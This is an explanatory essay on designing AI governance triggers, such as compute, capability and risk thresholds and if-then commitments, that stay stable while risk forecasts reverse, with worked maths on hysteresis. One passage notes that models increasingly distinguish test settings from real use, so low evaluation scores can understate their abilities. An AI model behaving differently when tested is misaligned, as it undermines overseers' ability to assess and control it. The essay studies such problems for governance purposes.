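# Designing AI governance triggers that stay stable when risk forecasts keep reversing

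## What a governance trigger is and how it becomes unstable

A governance trigger is a rule that imposes or lifts an obligation when a stated condition holds. In AI governance, the condition usually concerns a model's size or capabilities, and the obligation may be a safeguard, a safety test, a report to a regulator or a halt to development. Such rules appeal to companies and governments because nobody knows when, or whether, a given danger will arrive. That uncertainty also makes the rules hard to keep stable, because experts and developers revise their views of AI risk up and down. A rule that follows every revision becomes erratic, but people are tempted to rewrite or ignore one that follows none.

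### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger depends on a signal, which is a measurement or judgement such as the amount of computation used to train a model, a test score or an expert forecast. The threshold is the level of the signal at which someone must act, and the obligation is what they must do. Somebody has to declare whether the signal has reached the threshold. There should also be a rule for ending the obligation.

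Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version) is a working example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests new models for dangerous abilities. If the results put a model "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, the company may release it under its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2 (for AI Safety Level). If the model has passed a threshold, the company must first put the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirm through a follow-up assessment that the model doesn't need even stricter ones. Anthropic itself decides which case applies. The phrase "sufficiently far away" creates a buffer between the level at which action starts and the level that people believe to be dangerous.

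When an obligation should switch off gets much less attention. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris that treated thresholds as points, set in advance, above which a developer needs to add safeguards. This definition doesn't specify when the obligation ends, and the obvious inference is that it ends at the same level. A rule can instead have an on-threshold, where the obligation starts, and a lower off-threshold, where it stops. Between the two levels, the obligation applies only if it was already in force. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

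A trigger's behavior depends on timing as well as the threshold level. The dwell time is the minimum period a rule must stay in one state before it may change. The review cadence is how often someone measures the signal or reconsiders the rule. For instance, under the policy Anthropic (2026) adopted in February, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. All these settings affect how often the trigger fires when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or fails to fire when it is present (a missed alarm). When the signal is imperfect, lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

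### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a trigger set at a specific amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes compute as easy to measure, relevant to many different risks, and known long before any harm occurs, but rates it an unreliable proxy for risk.

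Compute thresholds become unstable partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation and can add ability without much further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model compute for longer while it answers. The paper finds no existing compute regime that attaches an obligation to the last technique, known as inference scaling. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that inference scaling could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it, although many of the techniques he considered hit a plateau. He tentatively proposed a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later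 training equips them to use heavy computation when answering. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is less hopeful and calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Compute does, however, make a trigger more stable. The total for a finished training run does not go down, and two competent auditors with the same records and accounting rules should arrive at roughly the same number. A compute trigger therefore rarely switches back and forth. Its weakness is that the threshold gradually becomes a worse indicator of the danger it was chosen to represent.

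A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) places it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the example of a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

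This is far closer to what people fear than a count of arithmetic steps, but far harder to measure. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have novices make and release the weapon. Testers can instead use laboratory work on harmless substitutes, which is slow and expensive, or sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easier questions is probably some way from the threshold, but a good score is only weak evidence that it has crossed it. Scores can also be too low because the prompting was clumsy, or too high because the model memorised the answers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that company thresholds often leave it unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, which in cybersecurity can change whether a model crosses the threshold.

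A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI developers should adopt such limits. If a company sets the limit before estimating the risk, it is harder to decide afterwards that the estimate is acceptable. A risk threshold also avoids committing the company to a particular safeguard too early, because it limits only the level of risk.

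They acknowledge that estimating risks from AI is extremely hard, and that a threshold gives whoever produces the estimate a reason to produce a low one. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Risk thresholds may also inform decisions directly without determining them, and could have a larger role if estimates improve. At the Paris workshop, some participants doubted that a novel, general-purpose technology with few recorded incidents could support numerical risk thresholds like those in aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also novel when its industry began to discuss thresholds. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that, in practice, companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold.

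A risk estimate also changes with everything that affects harm, including attackers, safeguards and society's defences. It is the most relevant of these signals and probably the least stable.

### Why developers and legislators adopted if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named action if a model reaches a named threshold. In Karnofsky's version, a model with capability X must have safeguards Y, and the developer delays deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

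The promise appealed partly because it did not require agreement about the future. People who expect dangerous AI next year can support it, and so can sceptics who expect it never to come, because the sceptics foresee little burden beyond the testing. The arrangement addresses what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench useless measures if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Companies also wanted a deadline for their own staff. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, says the company would not have achieved its resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model past its restrictions) without the policy.

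Karnofsky observes that it is much easier for regulation to require what developers already do than what nobody does. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice build on existing practice by having developers create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. As of February 2026, he saw nothing close to a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

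An if-then commitment contains no forecast, so it stays the same even if experts push back their expected date for dangerous AI by five years. People then argue about whether the condition has been met, and Anthropic concedes that it found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. This is precautionary activation, which means applying an obligation because nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, before anyone has shown that it has.

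Some commitments also contain an escape clause, which lets the committed party depart from the rule under stated conditions. Karnofsky's 2024 sample wording would free a company from its promise if a rival that ignored such promises came close to building more capable models.

### Three kinds of instability

A trigger can switch an obligation on and off even when the model has not changed. Suppose the threshold is a test score of 50, the model's true level is also 50, and each run of the test is equally likely to land above or below it. Over ten runs, the obligation will change state four or five times on average. These reversals matter because safeguards can take a lot of work to put in place. According to Karnofsky, protecting against jailbreaks at Anthropic meant building filters into production systems, keeping them cheap enough to run, handling customers' requests for exemptions, and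 getting partners who serve the models to run the same filters. A company that dismantled all that after one score below the threshold would have to rebuild it the next time a score came in above.

In other cases the signal stays the same and someone changes the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework. At that level, the framework calls for a halt to further development until stricter safeguards are ready. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework. The rewrite may not loosen the rules, and OpenAI was also adding monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. But revising a framework when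 a model may be reaching its threshold leaves outsiders unsure whether the company has learned something or wants fewer constraints. The record across developers is not reassuring, since three quarters of the material changes to their frameworks traced in *Silent Revision* (2026) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

A threshold can move even if nobody edits it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that most frameworks compare a new model with what is already available. Every release therefore raises the baseline for the next. A model that would look alarming compared with a world without AI may look like a small step up from last year's models.

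The remaining weakness is the obligation, which a company may drop when it starts to constrain what the company does. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that, at the higher thresholds, the company would protect its models against state-backed attackers or pause if it could not. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in the time available without a pause or something like one. Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026, before reaching those thresholds. He predicts that when a company makes such a promise only to look good, the promise "will likely simply be abandoned" at the point where it would clearly constrain the company.

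If a trigger imposes too heavy an obligation, it can bias the assessment of whether it has been met, even before anyone abandons the commitment. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung feared that the same incentive would affect risk estimates.

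Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and he argues that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to the change was rather negative, came to prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. The critics are right that a rule gives outsiders little to rely on if the party it binds can rewrite it. But stricter wording would not necessarily have held, because the company could have revised that too.

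These problems need different remedies. Separate thresholds for turning a rule on and off can keep it from flipping back and forth, but they don't stop a company from editing its own threshold. That problem calls for limits on who may change the rule and when. If a party keeps dropping an obligation, the obligation needs outside enforcement or has to be light enough for that party to meet.

### Why an assessment of risk goes down

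A given model rarely becomes less capable. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same, and it may become more capable in practice after release as people find better prompts, connect it to more tools or give it more computation at inference. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but current methods can be fragile. So when someone lowers the risk assessment of an unchanged model, the reason is usually something outside the model.

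Risk estimates often fall because of better tests. Testers may discover that a high score rested on memorised questions, or a careful trial may show that novices with the model do no better than novices without it. If a model has been in wide use for a year and investigators find no serious harm that it made possible, the first estimate was perhaps too high, though one year without such harm is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Outside defences can also lower the risk itself. Karnofsky notes that sufficient restrictions on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, could make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

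Stronger safeguards also lower the risk, but they are a poor reason to lift an obligation. Suppose the risk is now low because filters block nearly every dangerous request. If that low risk allowed the filters to be removed, the danger would return and the trigger would have to fire again. A rule can avoid this loop by basing the obligation on what the model could do without safeguards, and using the risk that remains with them only to judge whether they are sufficient. Bengio and colleagues find that company frameworks commonly call for assessments both with and without safeguards.

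All of these are news, meaning that the world or the evidence about it has changed. Noise is movement in the signal that would have occurred even if neither had changed, because testers drew another sample of questions or recruited another group of volunteers. A good trigger should respond to news and ignore noise. Repeating the measurement helps to tell them apart, since random variation averages out over many measurements and a real change persists.

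Repeating a test does not correct an error that always runs in the same direction. If a new prompt brings out a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed, the higher score is real evidence of danger, because an attacker could find that prompt too. A low score is weaker evidence, because the test may have missed the ability again and models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. This is a reason to require more evidence for lifting an obligation than for imposing it. But better evidence takes time to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk and still found the results ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

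## How often assessments of AI risk have reversed

Since early 2025, forecasts of when AI will reach a given level have moved by years in both directions. The results of randomised trials of how much AI helps its users have also reversed direction. Scores on fixed tests have been much steadier, and most disagreement about them is over what they mean.

### Forecasts of dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes reasons for its revisions, which makes its changes of mind unusually easy to follow. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of it happening, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for a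 "superhuman coder".

By the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project had a new forecasting model and later dates. It tracked a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians, or had taken Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so part of the reported delay came from the comparison. But Lifland's own median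 had moved about two years later.

The dates soon came forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put Kokotajlo's median at mid 2028 and Lifland's at mid 2030. Much of the evidence came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon he believed an automated coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was in how he interpreted the measurements, and at one doubling every four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

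In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The update added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which left the forecasters "somewhat more confident". They also judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, up from about 65% in February's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

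Their next revision, less than three months later, was the sharpest. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance to a speed-up as large as METR's figures implied.

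The August forecast was not necessarily careless, because events with a 4% chance do happen. But a single report about one company was the largest reason for the change, and the group published so quickly that it warned readers about possible modelling errors. An obligation tied to the group's forecasts would have depended on the same report and been exposed to the same possible errors.

Other forecasters also changed their views. Later in November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected further changes of mind after METR's report. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, now thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) recalled an earlier swing,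 in which timelines shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and by the end of that year were longer than before those models appeared. Opinion in this community therefore reversed at least twice in under two years.

Some of this movement was probably noise, but the forecasts also erred in a consistent direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd found that his own published forecasts had also been too slow. Smoothing the forecasts would have made them steadier but would not have corrected this error, and a trigger that required superforecasters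 to agree would have fired late.

### Trials of AI and programmers' productivity

Experimental results can also reverse, although they should be more stable than opinions because researchers fix the method in advance. METR's work on software developers is an example. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded their time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

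METR (2026) repeated the August 2025 trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the 47 new developers an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Among the returning developers, the estimated effect had changed from a slowdown to a speedup in less than a year, a shift of 37 percentage points. However, both intervals include zero, so the second trial did not show on its own that AI helped.

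METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any task took. METR believes the missing people and tasks were the ones that gained most from AI, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

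This flaw gets worse as AI tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. A trial of this design can report a modest effect because the true effect has grown large. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, reports an average speed-up of 6%, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to speed up substantially. This fits METR's explanation but doesn't show what happened on the tasks nobody submitted.

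Surveying people directly avoids the selection problem, but their impressions of how much AI speeds them up can differ from measured times. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, and a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew how far such impressions had diverged from measured times before. By August, Kokotajlo had to choose a figure for how much AI was speeding up coding at leading companies. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's trial suggested 1.04 to 1.2 times and a survey of Anthropic's employees suggested four times, and that he chose two. Measures taken within months of each other differed by as much as most of the changes over time, so a trigger based on "AI speed-up" would depend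 heavily on who chose the measure.

### Trials of AI help with biological tasks

The evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons has been just as hard to interpret. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked out steps in creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

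The risk looked higher in 2025. In a small trial that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4, participants spent up to two days drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

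A much larger trial then tested people in the laboratory rather than on paper. The research organisation Active Site, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly gave 153 novices either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and had them attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those without it. So few people finished in either group that the comparison could hardly have detected a moderate benefit, although a headline could fairly report that AI had made no difference. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a substantial hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

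These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials used different models and different tasks. Writing a plan takes knowledge that a chatbot can supply, while cell culture also takes hands-on practice. An assessor who read the results in order would have relaxed in 2024, become alarmed in 2025 and relaxed again in 2026, even though the underlying ability of AI models almost certainly rose throughout.

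### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Within about two months, analysts had published estimates of the leap that were hard to reconcile.

Early outside results came from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Capturing the network requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The institute warned that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts.

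About a month after the announcement, *How good is Mythos?* compared the public test results with the existing trend. The post estimated that the model was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend on cyber ability, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was level with Mythos or slightly further ahead. The post also noted that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 of "The Last Ones" in its best attempt. Being the first to finish therefore exaggerated Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6, as a pass mark can when one model just passes and another just misses.

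In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Its low end is above the optimistic end of the earlier estimate. Both calculations allowed for random error, but neither accounted for the choices that mattered most.

One of these was the version of the model tested. Some evaluators had tested an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. The institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not finish a harder simulated network, "Cooling Tower", but the stronger version finished it in three of ten attempts. The analysts also disagreed about a test called CyberGym. *How good is Mythos?* treated its results as the best evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%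 and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch AI considered the test essentially saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the highest achievable score for the test to separate them. Newer tests, on which models were further from the maximum score, showed a wide gap.

Epoch AI has the stronger case on exploiting known flaws because it used the later version and harder tests. The evidence on finding new flaws was inconclusive. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's programme offered partners up to $100 million in credits, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, which is heavily audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

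What swung here was a comparison with a trend. Nobody disputed that the model had captured the 32-step network in three of ten attempts.

### A test for excess movement

Forecasts should change when evidence arrives, so a record of changes does not show that anyone reasoned badly. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a way to tell when forecasts change too much, based on the idea that people who learn should, on average, become more certain. A forecaster who keeps making large revisions but remains just as unsure is probably reacting to something other than information.

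Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*. Her uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when she is sure either way. The movement in her forecast is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *q* be her next probability, which she doesn't know yet. The average value of *q* must be *p*, because if she expected to be more worried tomorrow she should already be more worried today. Writing E for an average over what she might learn, the expected squared change is

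E[(*q* − *p*)²] = E[*q*²] − *p*².

The expected fall in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = E[*q*²] − *p*².

The two are equal at every step, so their sums are equal over any number of steps.

Now take a forecaster who starts at 20% and moves to 60%, 30% and then 70%.

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
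| 70% | 0.16 | 0.21 |

A rational forecaster who starts at 20% should expect total movement of 0.16 over the life of the question, even if she eventually learns the answer. This forecaster's movement is already 0.41, more than two and a half times that amount, yet her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.21.

She may still be rational. The equality holds only on average, and strong evidence sometimes favors one side and then the other. Because movement can't be negative and its expected value is at most 0.16, the chance that a rational forecaster starting at 20% shows movement of 0.41 or more is no more than 39%, a limit too loose to show that she is irrational. People also tend to notice the forecasts that swing the most, so a hand-picked example is even weaker evidence. If hundreds of separate forecasts showed the same surplus on average, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

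Other fields have produced that kind of evidence. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn. The average movement in their expectations was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty, compared with 100% under rational updating. Simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the excess movement.

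A surplus can come from noise or from overreaction. If each reported probability contains an independent random error of about five percentage points, every revision adds roughly 0.005 to movement, or 0.06 over twelve revisions, even if the forecaster's belief never changes. With overreaction, the belief itself moves too far. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise too much after each ambiguous model release and too little after decisive evidence.

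The test needs repeated probabilities for one event with a fixed deadline, so nobody can properly run it on the AI Futures Project's headline dates. The published summaries mostly give medians for a milestone that changed from superhuman coder to automated coder to superhuman AI researcher. Adding more forecasters would help less than it seems, because many of them revised their views in November 2026 after reading the same METR report, so their forecasts are far from independent. The record therefore shows that forecasts swing widely, but not that the forecasters were irrational.

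### Signals steady enough to carry a trigger

For a trigger, these swings matter whether or not they were rational. An obligation that applied whenever Lifland's median forecast for automated coding fell before 2031 would have been in force in April 2025, lapsed by the start of 2026 and returned in April 2026, ignoring a slight change in the milestone. Forecast dates can prompt people to test sooner, but they have been too unstable to determine when a burdensome safeguard applies. Human trials measure the danger more directly, but they are rare, and differences in their design have affected the results as much as differences between models.

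Indexes that combine many tests are better, provided the rule uses the level of one named index. Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of trend on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and, by the estimate in *How good is Mythos?*, about one month ahead on Epoch AI's. An index's growth rate is less dependable than its level. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on METR's findings, Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward. The ratio of the new pace to the old ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on METR's assumptions about how difficult the questions were.

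Results on fixed tasks have held up best among the measures of ability. Once a model has captured a particular simulated network unaided, later arguments about trends don't change that result. But scores can also be stable because a test no longer tracks improvement. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, barely moved for nearly a year while models became far more useful to programmers. OpenAI then audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found material faults in 59.4% of those audited. A rule based on that test would not have triggered, because the test was faulty, even as models improved.

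The compute used in a finished training run is even steadier, but it is a poor guide to danger. Performance on a fixed, named set of tasks is therefore the best available signal for a capability threshold, as long as evaluators test the version people will use and replace the tasks before models reach the maximum score.

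## Theory of separate thresholds for switching on and off

Test scores vary slightly between runs, even when the tasks stay the same. Whoever writes a trigger therefore has to decide how much evidence should switch an obligation on and how much should switch it off. Statisticians and economists have studied both questions for decades, mostly as they apply to factories, investments and pollution.

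### The one-shot rule

The simplest case is a single decision. A precaution costs *C*. Without it, a harm that has probability *p* would cause a loss of *L*. If the precaution prevents the harm completely, acting costs *C* for certain and not acting costs *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson apply this to users of weather forecasts. If protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the user should protect whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. When forecasts are just over 10%, protection will be unnecessary about nine times in ten, but a user who protects every time will still be better off than one who waits for a higher probability. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too low.

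If the precaution removes only part of the harm, *L* must be the loss avoided, not the whole loss. A safeguard that costs 10 and halves a loss of 100 is worth having above a probability of 20%, not 10%. For AI, people disagree about *L* by far more than a factor of two. Even if two people agree on the probability, one who thinks the loss would be a thousand times the cost of the safeguard should act at 0.1%, while one who thinks it would be ten times the cost should wait for 10%.

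Reapplying the rule at every review causes trouble when *p* is close to *C*/*L*, because small errors push the estimate above the threshold one month and below it the next. At the threshold, acting and not acting have the same expected cost, so flipping between them matters only when the change itself is expensive, as it is for the filters that Anthropic had to build into its production systems. The one-shot rule leaves out that expense.

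### How much a gap between thresholds helps

Suppose a model's true score on a test is 50, the score at which danger begins. Each of 20 reviews produces one reading, with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 5.

With a single threshold at 50, the obligation has an even chance of switching at each of the 19 reviews after the first, so it switches 9.5 times on average.

Now suppose the obligation starts only when a reading exceeds 55 and stops only when one drops below 45. Each threshold is one standard deviation from the true value, so a reading falls beyond it 16% of the time. The chance of a switch at each review is therefore 16%, whichever state the obligation is in, which gives about three switches.

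The designer could instead leave the on-threshold at 50 and lower the off-threshold to 40. When the obligation is off, it has a 50% chance of starting at the next review. When it is on, it has only a 2.3% chance of stopping, because 40 is two standard deviations below the truth. In the long run it is in force for 0.5/(0.5 + 0.023) of the time, or about 96%. The expected number of switches is 19 × 2 × 0.96 × 0.023, or about 0.8. (A rule that begins with the obligation off adds roughly one more, the first activation.)

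These counts assume the true level is exactly 50. The table repeats the calculation for one model safe by five points and another dangerous by five points.

| | Single threshold at 50 | On at 55, off at 45 | On at 50, off at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in 20 reviews, true level 50 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Time in force, true level 45 | 16% | 4% | 50% |
| Time in force, true level 50 | 50% | 50% | 96% |
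| Time in force, true level 55 | 84% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Average reviews to start after a rise to 55 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Average reviews to stop after a fall to 45 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The gap from 45 to 55 reduces switching, and it also means the obligation is correctly on or off more often, because its state depends on earlier readings as well as the latest one. A dangerous model is without the obligation 4% of the time instead of 16%. However, the obligation takes about one extra review to switch on when the danger first appears. Moving the gap down to 40–50 removes that delay and almost every missed alarm, but a model that is safely below the line is then restricted half the time. If reviews are quarterly, the 6.3 reviews needed to lift the obligation take about 19 months.

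Averaging several readings at each review can partly substitute for a gap between the thresholds. It narrows the range of true levels at which a single-threshold trigger flips, but a model exactly on the threshold still has an even chance of landing on either side, however many readings the testers average. With a gap, averaging reduces switching at every true level. Four readings per review would halve the standard deviation and, with thresholds at 45 and 55, cut the number of switches from three to about 0.4.

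*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease to guide a doctor's choice. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without further tests, and between the two, the doctor should test. An AI trigger could work the same way, with a middle range in which the existing obligation continues and the developer must also run a slower, better evaluation. This would shorten the time spent in the middle range if the evaluation can settle the question in time.

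All the figures above assume that errors are independent between readings. No choice of thresholds will correct an error that every reading shares, such as the effect of memorised answers.

### Dixit's model of entry and exit

Noise is one reason to separate the thresholds. Avinash Dixit's 1989 paper *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* gives another, which applies even when everyone can see the signal perfectly.

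Dixit considered a firm that can make one unit of a product a year. Starting production costs a lump sum *k*, stopping costs *l*, and the firm gets neither back. If it stops, it has to pay *k* again to restart. While it operates, it pays a running cost *w* and receives the market price *P*, which changes randomly. In his central case, *w* is 1, *k* is 4, stopping is free, the interest rate *ρ* is 2.5%, and the price has no trend and a volatility *σ* of 10% a year.

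If the firm expected the current price to last forever, it would enter above *w* + *ρk*, which is 1.10, and leave below *w* − *ρl*, which is 1.00. Between those prices it would keep doing what it was already doing, so sunk costs alone create a narrow gap between the entry and exit prices.

Uncertainty makes the gap far wider. To find out how much, Dixit wrote down what the firm is worth when idle and when active:

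idle: *BP*^*β*

active: *AP*^(−*α*) + *P*/*ρ* − *w*/*ρ*.

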